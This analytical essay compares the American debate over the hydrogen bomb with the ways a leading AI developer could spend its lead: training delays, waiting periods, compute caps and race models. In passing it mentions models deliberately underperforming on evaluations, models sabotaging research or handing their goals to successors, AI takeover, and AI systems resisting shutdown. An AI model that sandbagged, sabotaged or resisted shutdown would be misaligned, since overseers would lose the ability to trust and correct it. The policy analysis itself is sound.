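The size of the American lead depends on which Soviet test counts as the first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union was nine months behind if any device that burns fusion fuel counts, as in Bostrom's list of strategic technologies, and about three years behind if only the two-stage design counts. The longer figure is the better measure because King, an American bomb that used no fusion, was already as powerful as the Soviet device of 1953.

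Nobody in Washington knew in 1949 how long the lead would be. McMahon thought Stalin might have the Super within three years, while Oppenheimer's committee thought the Soviet Union might not have it within ten. The Soviet Union took six years to build it.

### York's case that waiting would have cost little

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He published his answer in a 1975 article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He supposed that the Soviet Union would have kept working on a hydrogen bomb anyway, and that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, as the committee recommended, and tested King by November 1952 at the latest.

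On these assumptions, the Soviet Union tests its first fusion device in August 1953, as it really did. American analysts see from the fallout that the explosion was partly thermonuclear, and the United States begins a crash program. At the pace of the real program, it tests an equivalent of Mike in April 1956. York thought the work would probably go faster, because computers had improved and the booster work would have supplied experimental data, so he put the earliest date at September 1955.

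He compared these dates with two possible Soviet ones:

| | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the United States is somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. York considered this difference unimportant because a country usually needs several years after a first test to build a large number of weapons, and American factories could produce more. In the most probable case, Soviet designers take longer because no American test has shown them that a much better design exists.

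York also saw a chance, though much less than even, of avoiding the superbomb altogether. The delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, and both were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been.

York's worst case uses up the entire three-year American lead. He still considered the harm small because he thought American security rested on the atomic arsenal. The two-thirds rule supports him for the first Soviet bomb. At 1.6 megatons, it would have destroyed only about twice the area that King could, so two or three Kings would have matched it. But a bomb as large as Mike would have destroyed about seven times as much area as King, so the United States could not have delayed its own program for long after the Soviet Union learned to build bombs of that size.

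The dates make it harder to accept that there was even a small chance of avoiding the weapon. Stalin ruled until March 1953, and in York's scenario the United States resumes work that August. Khrushchev became head of the Soviet Communist Party in September, so the delay would have ended just before he took over, unless Washington had kept waiting after the Soviet test.

### What Moscow was doing

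York wrote before Soviet records were open and believed that both countries started high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. The Soviet program was older. According to *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), a group under Yakov Zeldovich had worked since 1946 on a design called the Tube, which was based on the American Super that the Soviets had learned about from Fuchs. In June 1948 the government recruited more physicists, including Andrei Sakharov. By that autumn Sakharov had proposed a different design, the Layercake, which compressed alternating layers of material. The Soviet Union tested this design in 1953.

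The Soviet program's early start weakens York's most probable case, but not his worst case, which uses the actual Soviet date and so already includes that start. In his report on the Layercake, Sakharov suggested using an extra plutonium charge to compress the device, two years before Ulam had a similar idea. A program that had got so far on its own might not have needed an American example to reach the two-stage design.

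The worst case could also have been worse if Soviet physicists had made use of a report that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union in 1948. It included the idea of compression by radiation, but Zeldovich did not see its importance. In March 1949 Beria refused to let the head of Sakharov's group read the intelligence. Gorelik thinks Sakharov would have understood the idea better than Teller did at the time, and calls Beria's refusal good luck for humanity.

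If the Soviet Union had tested a two-stage bomb in 1953, an American program that began only then would have been two or three years behind. During that time the United States would have depended on its atomic bombs, and whether they were enough would have mattered a great deal.

Bethe and Teller disagreed about how likely the Soviet program was to discover the two-stage design. Bethe thought the design came from a series of accidents and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet program took the same course. Teller considered it a modest step from ideas already familiar in 1946. If Bethe was right, a leader that held back could expect its rival to miss the design for years. Sakharov and his colleagues found it in 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam. This supports Teller's view, although by then the Soviet scientists knew that the Americans had set off an enormous explosion.

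### Whether Stalin would have held back

Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, sided with Teller on the politics as well. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik quotes, he wrote that Stalin and Beria knew what the new weapon could do and would not have given it up in any case. They would have taken an American halt, even a temporary one, as a trick or a sign of weakness, and either way would have pressed ahead to profit from it.

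Holloway reached much the same view of Stalin in *Stalin and the Bomb*. He told the Nuclear Museum that he had interviewed Sakharov and other leading figures in the Soviet project and had twice visited Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos.

Sakharov's account is strong evidence against the committee's hope that the American example would limit the arms race. He knew the program from inside, although he was a junior physicist in 1949 and was inferring what Stalin would have thought. His account is much weaker evidence about whether restraint was safe, because York assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead, and so did the committee when it pointed to the atomic arsenal as protection.

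The American decision also affected the Soviet program. On February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered work on both the Layercake and the Tube. It would probably have built a hydrogen bomb anyway, but the announcement gave it a reason to hurry.

Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have depended less on Stalin's goodwill than the majority's example would have. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books calls the pledge the "neglected alternative" and compares it to a ban on thermonuclear tests, with the United States going ahead only if the effort failed. The pledge relied on Americans noticing a violation, and Fermi and Rabi were right that they could, since American monitors detected the Soviet fusion test of 1953.

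But by then, the Soviet designers would have been working for years. A pledge would therefore have protected the United States only if the country had continued its own theoretical work and booster tests, so that it could start a full program quickly.

Stalin might have refused the pledge, or signed it and cheated. Either way, Washington would have learned something about him, and a crash program begun afterward would have had more support from scientists, some of whom refused to work on the bomb in 1950. Truman never made the offer, so the best evidence of how Stalin would have reacted is only Sakharov's judgement.

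### The proposal to postpone the Mike test

A second chance to wait came in 1952. A State Department panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer, proposed postponing the Mike test, which was planned for November 1, three days before the presidential election. Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief and a member of the panel, took the proposal to Secretary of State Dean Acheson.

Bush objected that a president about to leave office would be committing his successor. He also thought the test would end the last chance of an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests, which each side could have checked by watching for the other's explosions. He believed the test would help Soviet designers as well. Oppenheimer said at his 1954 security hearing that the panel had expected the Soviet Union to learn a lot from it.

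This proposal was closer to the surgical pause than the advice of 1949 was, because the United States would have completed the research, built the device and stopped just before an irreversible step. Waiting would also have had little effect on the supply of usable weapons, because Mike weighed about 80 tons and officials expected to need 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the arsenal.

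In hindsight, the American lead was three years, so a six-month postponement would have used up a sixth of it, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time. In May 1952 Bethe wrote that no amount of work could give the United States a lasting monopoly, and that publicly intensifying the effort would push the Soviet Union harder. In August Teller replied that the Soviet Union might well be far ahead. Teller had earlier demanded a test four to six months before the date Los Alamos proposed. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Bethe's history describes this as technically impossible.

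Truman would have welcomed a delay until after the election but did not order one. Mike exploded on schedule, and Eisenhower learned of it from a secret memorandum after he had won. Two years later, officials used Oppenheimer's support for postponement as evidence that he was a security risk, and the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance. Advisers who saw this would have had good reason not to suggest waiting.

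### Whether Mike's fallout helped the Soviet Union

The mixture of isotopes in the debris of a two-stage explosion can show a skilled laboratory that the fusion fuel was compressed far more than ordinary explosives could compress it. Hirsch and Mathews argue that Soviet scientists may have learned the principle this way. Bethe told them that the debris could definitely have helped, and that he would have expected the Soviet Union to need about three years to analyse it and build a bomb. They also report that the United States gave British scientists debris from the Soviet test of 1955, and that the British learned the key to the design from it.

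Soviet accounts do not support the claim that Soviet scientists learned about compression from Mike's debris. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after an American test to look for traces, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Yulii Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, later said that his country could not yet analyse fallout well enough in 1952 to get anything useful from it. Participants have an interest in saying that they invented the bomb themselves, but the chronology supports their account. According to Gorelik, Soviet scientists did not recognize that the Tube was a dead end until late 1953. If they had learned about compression from the debris, they would hardly have spent another year on a design without it.

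Mike could have helped the Soviets even without chemical analysis of its debris. The ten-megaton explosion proved that some design could produce far more energy than the Layercake, and York thought this knowledge alone was a powerful stimulus. Bravo may have been another, since it came in the same year as the Soviet breakthrough and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, where scientists outside the American program could study it. Postponing Mike would have delayed the proof. That would have gained little time if Sakharov's group was about to find the design anyway, but perhaps several years if Bethe was right that the discovery was an accident.

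## What an AI lead could be spent on, and how much time each measure buys

In 1952 Oppenheimer's panel wanted to postpone the Mike test mainly so that diplomats could try for a ban. An AI developer with a lead could use the time in many more ways. It could postpone a training run, keep its new models out of capabilities research, or move chips from that research to customers and safety work. It could also improve its security, let outsiders examine its models, give defenders early access to them, and put off permanent decisions.

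Forecasters have estimated how long some of these measures would delay the leader. The delay is a benefit, but each month of it uses up a month of the lead.

### Postponing a training run

Building an AI model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly low.

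The delay is so short because the researchers keep working. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, final training runs take only about 10 percent of the compute that goes into AI research and development. A company that postpones a run can use the chips for more experiments and start the run later with better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply what developers get from the same compute by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, six weeks of research makes a run worth

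3.5^(6/52) ≈ 1.16

times as much. The late run therefore produces a stronger model than the punctual one would have.

A pause that also covers experiments would cause much more delay. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which Irving considers much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. For a pause imposed by law, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently. The project sees such a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

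### Keeping new models out of capabilities research

Amodei proposes five principles for a federal AI law: risk assessments by the companies, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research. It would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. States could pass stricter laws.

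annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule could operate. During training, a company saves versions of the model called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and the clock would start. For a set number of days, beginning at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

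The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, annawang argues, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait: companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Models would then probably reach the public before the company's own researchers could use them. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. It would have the most effect if AI was greatly speeding up research. If AI was contributing little, older models would be nearly as useful, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to object.

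Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that bind only the company from uniform rules that also cover outside users. Only uniform rules would prevent a rival with paid access to the new model from using it for research before the company does.

### Moving compute to customers and safety research

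A more direct way to slow down is to limit how much compute a company spends on capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share spent on customers from 19 to 51 percent. Other research, including safety work, rises from 4 to 11 percent, as does the share for software that watches for misuse.

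Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the period when recursive self-improvement makes progress extremely fast.

Companies would have to show that they were keeping to the cap by logging every job on their chips and sorting the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. Work that helped both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the plan's website, suggests that companies publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the other categories, and that an outside auditor verify them. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error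 to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be spending up to 21 percent.

Enforcing a waiting period requires the same accounts of chip use. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could observe the waiting period on the chips that auditors see while using its new model for research on chips that they don't.

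The AI Futures Project also suggests setting minimum shares for how companies use their chips, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety share for capabilities research would then pay for work that also benefited its competitors. However, staff might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments because they would have to reveal them. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, allow exceptions to the publication rule for sensitive code, and raise the share if the system worked.

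Any increase in safety research's share of compute has to come from customers or from capabilities research. The economist Li Gan (2026) compares the two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking compute from customers uses up none of the lead but gives them less service. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

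In Gan's main scenario, customers are the cheaper source of compute if they can later use the chips that capabilities research frees up when it finishes. Capabilities research becomes the cheaper source when it takes more than about 64 percent of compute. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so capabilities research is the cheaper source for that company.

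Gan's main scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Giving up customer services worth about two months, and spending more of the safety compute early, lowers it to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. These results depend on assumptions about how safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, but they show that the leader might reduce the risk a lot before it gives up any of its lead.

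### How long the delays are

Gould and Bostock (2026) also modelled waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The table compares their results with the other estimates.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
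| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
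| 15 percent cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week postponement because it applies to every new model, while the postponement happens once. But each wait costs less than its full length, because research goes on with the best model that has already completed its wait. Suppose a new model would make research g times as fast as the previous one does. A wait of w days then costs about

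w × (1 − 1/g) days.

If the new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 12 days, or by 30 days if the model would double the speed. Häggström gets a total of 84 days for six generations of models by assuming that research stops during each 14-day wait. If research continued during the waits and each model doubled its speed, the total would be 42 days.

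The delays are longer for later milestones because, by then, more waits have added up and AI does more of the research. This is probably the main reason Gould and Bostock's figures are higher than Lifland's. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets of estimates are wrong.

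Lifland also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might make many small improvements without triggering it. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges.

The estimate for the compute cap comes from a different mechanism, and Gan's model allows a rough check on it. In that model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so halving the compute for research cuts its speed to about 71 percent. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost everything. Growing compute doubles the speed of research every 12 months. If a cap multiplies the speed by m, the same progress takes T months, where

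m × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent gives m = √(15/64) ≈ 0.48 and a T of about 27 months, a delay of nine months. Larsen and Dean's cap would start before AI had automated coding, so it would also slow progress toward that stage. Their estimate of a year is therefore plausible under Gan's assumptions.

Gould and Bostock point out that none of the waiting periods comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But the waiting periods fit more easily within the American lead over China, which most measurements put at four to eight months. A 60-day wait would use up about four months of that lead if Chinese developers kept their own pace. A year's delay is longer than the measured lead, so the United States could stay ahead only if Chinese developers slowed down too, either because they rely on copying or because Beijing wanted them to.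 Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to arrange something more durable, such as the inspected slowdown (Plan A) or joint shutdown (Plan S) described in *AI 2040*.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean would ideally use both rules, because a compute cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has a larger effect later. They slightly prefer the cap but would support whichever was more feasible.

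### Measures that hardly slow research

Better security for model weights takes staff time and makes research less convenient, but it can make the lead last longer. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and has a 50 percent chance of losing its whole lead to theft, so its expected lead is three months. Spending one month on security cuts the lead to five months. If that month's work lowers the chance of theft below 40 percent, the expected lead still rises above three months.

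Some of the work of protecting model weights cannot fit into a short slowdown. RAND, for example, expects its highest level of protection to take five years. The Institute for Progress recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them first in a government facility.

The risk of theft also limits how long a leader should stay near the dangerous stage. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that lingering there gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model, so a leader that slows down without using the time could make things worse.

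Outside evaluators slow research only if they have the power to stop something. A competitor will match a slowdown more readily if evaluators have confirmed it. Amodei proposes giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases, with a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this, although he expects disputes because the science of assessing AI risk is immature.

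The government would need more staff to do any of this, and IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

A leader can also let defenders use a dangerous model before others have a comparable one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. The defenders' head start lasts until a comparable model is widely available. British government testers estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, so defenders would have about that long to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. The leader loses sales in the meantime.

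Defence is harder in biology, because people still have to develop a vaccine after a model identifies a possible virus. IFP suggests that in some fields attackers may benefit from new AI abilities before anyone can develop defences, and recommends government investment in protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

### Decisions that can stay provisional

Smyth argued that a decision not to build the hydrogen bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it, and the same reasoning applies to who controls very capable AI systems. IFP warns that a company whose internal models are far ahead of its public ones could gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. If a government or company gave one person or committee permanent control during an emergency, others might not be strong enough to take it back.

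A temporary arrangement could require several people or institutions to approve major uses of the systems, and could end on a fixed date unless an elected legislature renewed it. The approvals slow some decisions, and the arrangement works only if someone other than the holders of power can enforce the end date. That is another reason to keep the public's models from falling far behind the company's. A leader with a few months to spare can set this up more easily than one that thinks its rival will overtake it next week.

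It is also best to wait before deciding what rights AI systems should have. Nobody knows whether present or future systems have feelings or interests that matter morally. If governments granted them strong rights to own property or resist being switched off, and this proved a mistake, the systems might be able to defend those rights. If governments permanently ruled out any protection and the systems could suffer, the harm would grow with every copy that companies ran.

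Interim rules could ban easily avoidable mistreatment of AI systems and set a date for review. They could also require developers to keep the weights of retired models, because a deleted model cannot be restored. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storage costs little and does not shorten the lead.

### What needs time and what needs strong models

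Some preparation takes months or years no matter how good the models are. Legislatures have to pass laws, governments have to train inspectors, and hospitals and power companies have to install software fixes. Some tests are also slow. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear when many copies work together, a task lasts a long time, or a model builds up memories. More chips would not help much if a fault appears only after a model has worked for a month.

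Starting this kind of work early helps as much as slowing down. Suppose a security program takes 24 months and the dangerous stage is 18 months away. The leader needs a 6-month slowdown to finish in time if it starts now, and a 12-month slowdown if it waits six months.

As Amodei argues, other safety work needs strong models to study. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the period just before the dangerous stage a critical window, when preparation achieves the most. A six-month pause that ends before this window only delays it. If the compute overhang then speeds up progress inside the window, researchers have less time there than if nobody had paused.

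Because a leader can't see exactly where the window is, the same article argues for a cap that rises slowly and that regulators can adjust, rather than a complete stop. Once researchers have learned most of what they can from models at one level, they need somewhat stronger ones to make further progress. The AI Futures Project similarly criticizes its own compute proposal because a constant cap yields most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, when time is worth less.

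Gan recommends the opposite timing for compute. In his model, a company should give safety research the most compute relative to customers at the beginning, because early findings reduce all the later risk. A leader can follow both recommendations by using chips for safety research now and saving most of its slowdown for the critical window.

Waiting at a dangerous level also adds risk. Gan separates the risk that builds up each month a capable model is in use from the risk of each step to a stronger one. If a model brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every month, using it for six more months adds about 6 percentage points to the total risk. The extra time is worthwhile only if it reduces later risk by more than that.

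### How to tell whether a slowdown worked

Evaluators would first need to check that the slowdown happened. They could compare the company's best internal model with a forecast made beforehand, and repeat the comparison some months after the slowdown ended, in case progress had jumped back towards the old trend. Companies might make their models do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which would bring out hidden ability.

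*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes the ability to hold back AI development from the abilities to build the next level of AI safely and to judge how risky it is. A slowdown uses the first ability, so it achieves something only if one of the other two improves. Learning that a planned model is more dangerous than expected would count, even if nobody could yet make it safe.

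If companies recorded the day on which testers found each serious fault, regulators could see whether testers were still finding any late in a waiting period. If most of the faults in several models appeared in the first ten days, a 90-day wait would mainly slow research. If testers were still finding serious faults in the third month, 90 days would be too short. The data would have to come from the strongest models, since Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards handle most problems with today's systems but does not expect careful operation to be enough for much more capable ones.

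The most ambitious approach is to measure the risk directly. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside groups, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk for the months ahead, and that the government could then set a ceiling. Its example assumes a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed, and that a ceiling of roughly 1 percent per company per month could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

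A risk ceiling would reward companies for real safety improvements, such as choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. But the risk estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. Lifland therefore prefers to start with compute caps, while Amodei would have the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. IFP finds the benefits of pacing hard to measure and wants the government to define in advance which research activities would be dangerous enough to trigger pacing.

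The leader could also choose a measure of success before it slowed down, such as the share of deliberately hidden goals that independent teams can find. If that share rose from 40 to 80 percent in three months, there would be a good case for continuing. If it didn't rise, the leader would have reason to change its methods before using up more of its lead.

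## What models of races predict a leader will do

Whether a leader would take any of these measures depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists have studied that problem since about 1980 in models of companies racing for a patent. Later models add the chance that the winner's technology causes a disaster.

### How much safety a margin allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

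A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If the rival lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The rival therefore holds back as long as

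s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing. This is Δ / e, its margin divided by the enmity, or complete safety if the margin is larger than the enmity.

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of avoiding disaster and gets half the value of winning itself, which is also worth 0.3. Halving the enmity therefore raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the margin would.

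This leader puts as much of its lead into safety as it can, but a small lead still leaves it with a dangerous system. Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to narrow its lead over the second-best team. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five.

The model leaves out much of what makes a real leader hesitate to slow down. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so the leader never has to consider whether it could speed up again in time.

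### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the risk when teams know less. With two teams and the same figures, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both.

A team that knows neither team's capability has no reason to cut safety. Lowering its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it also adds a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. A team that knows it is weak does have a reason to cut, so the winner is dangerous when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut safety if their capabilities are close.

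Which level of information carries the most risk can change. If the enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that taking risks matters more than skill, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when everything is public.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models countries racing for a dangerous military technology and finds that public information is usually safer than private information. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while countries that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) notes an exception for very hostile races in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

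The American AI companies are close together in the race. The United States and China are further apart, so measuring that gap better is more likely to slow the race than to speed it up.

### When a trailing rival gives up

A leader could be much more cautious if its rival stopped competing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes when a rival will stop. In the paper's simplest model, a company's chance of making a discovery grows with its research experience, and the prize covers the cost of one company's research but not two companies'. One company starts slightly earlier than the other.

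A company that starts even slightly behind drops out at once, although it could still get lucky and make the discovery first. It knows that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against competition. The leader won't quit after that, so the follower would expect to lose money by competing.

The result changes if the follower can leapfrog (jump ahead of) the leader. This can happen when research has stages, because a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader does. It can also happen when companies learn about each other's progress late. In a third version, each company can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and sees what its rival did only afterwards.

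In a race for a prize of 100, taking one step costs 5 and rushing two steps costs 20. A rival two steps behind quits, and the leader continues one step at a time. If the companies are level near the finish, both rush. When the leader has one step to go and the rival has two, the rival could rush and tie if the leader always took one step. If the leader always rushed, the rival would quit and the leader's extra spending would be wasted. So both have to choose at random, with the leader rushing 60 percent of the time and the rival quitting 70 percent of the time.

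When companies learn of each other's progress faster, a smaller lead is enough to make the rival quit. A leader with prompt information can ease off because no rival can catch up unnoticed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the same information is dangerous, because a team that is slightly behind can always win by taking fewer precautions.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled races in two papers. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), luck plays no part. Every company but one drops out at the start, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

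In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) modeled a race with two equally difficult stages. They found that if the follower draws level, both companies speed up, because the leader now has more to lose and the follower more to win.

They also found that a company may either slow down or speed up when it first pulls ahead. A discouraged rival makes speed less urgent, but being closer to the prize makes each month of research more valuable. In most simulations in which the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up.

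| Model | Who gets the prize | Whether a follower can recover | What companies know | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, simplest version | The first to finish, and it repays only one | No | Each other's progress, at once | Has the race to itself |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, late information | The first to finish | Yes, from one step behind | Each other's progress, one period late | Relaxes when two steps ahead |
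| *Racing with Uncertainty* | The first to finish | Yes, with luck | Each other's progress | Works harder than the follower, and hardest when the gap is small |
| Grossman and Shapiro | The first to finish both stages | Yes, by finishing stage one | When a rival finishes a stage, at once | Works harder than the follower, and speeds up if caught |

The leader has slack only in the first two rows. A leader in a patent race uses that slack to save money, but an AI company could use it for testing.

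People in laboratory races follow these predictions loosely. In an experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players spent most when tied, less when ahead and least when behind. An older test of the Harris and Vickers model, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found only limited support for it. Leaders did not spend more than followers fairly close behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap grew.

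In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's risk of a setback. The planned tests found no effects. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and cautious people did not play more safely.

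In a further analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. If that move was unsafe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development rose by about 80 percent. Each step of lead lowered those odds by about a quarter when both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant and did not hold for players whose own last choice had been unsafe. This is weak evidence that a lead makes people careful and somewhat better evidence that they copy a rival's unsafe choices.

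### When the losers suffer too

Losing an AI race, like losing a patent race, costs a company its research budget, but the company could also suffer from a disaster the winner causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this added risk need not make every company more careful, because a disaster that hits everyone cancels out of the decision to go first.

Suppose that going first is worth 10, that a disaster is worth −100 to everyone, and that either company's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A company that goes first gets 10 − 10 = 0 on average, and one that lets its rival go first gets −10. The difference is 10 no matter how bad the disaster is.

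This reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway and is just as dangerous. It fails if the leader's restraint makes the rival hold back too, a case Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of AI that people know how to handle, rises steadily whatever the companies do. While the more advanced company's AI is above the threshold, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

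As an illustration, suppose that the threshold rises half as fast as a racing company improves. Racing adds 30 percent a year to a company's profits compared with staying at the threshold, but if both companies race, each takes half of that gain away from the other. Suppose also that the risk above the threshold is the same at every level. There are then three cases:

- If the risk of disaster is below 15 percent a year, both companies race, because racing together pays better than holding back together.
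- If it is between 15 and 30 percent, they may both race or both stay at the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above 30 percent, racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even when its rival races on.

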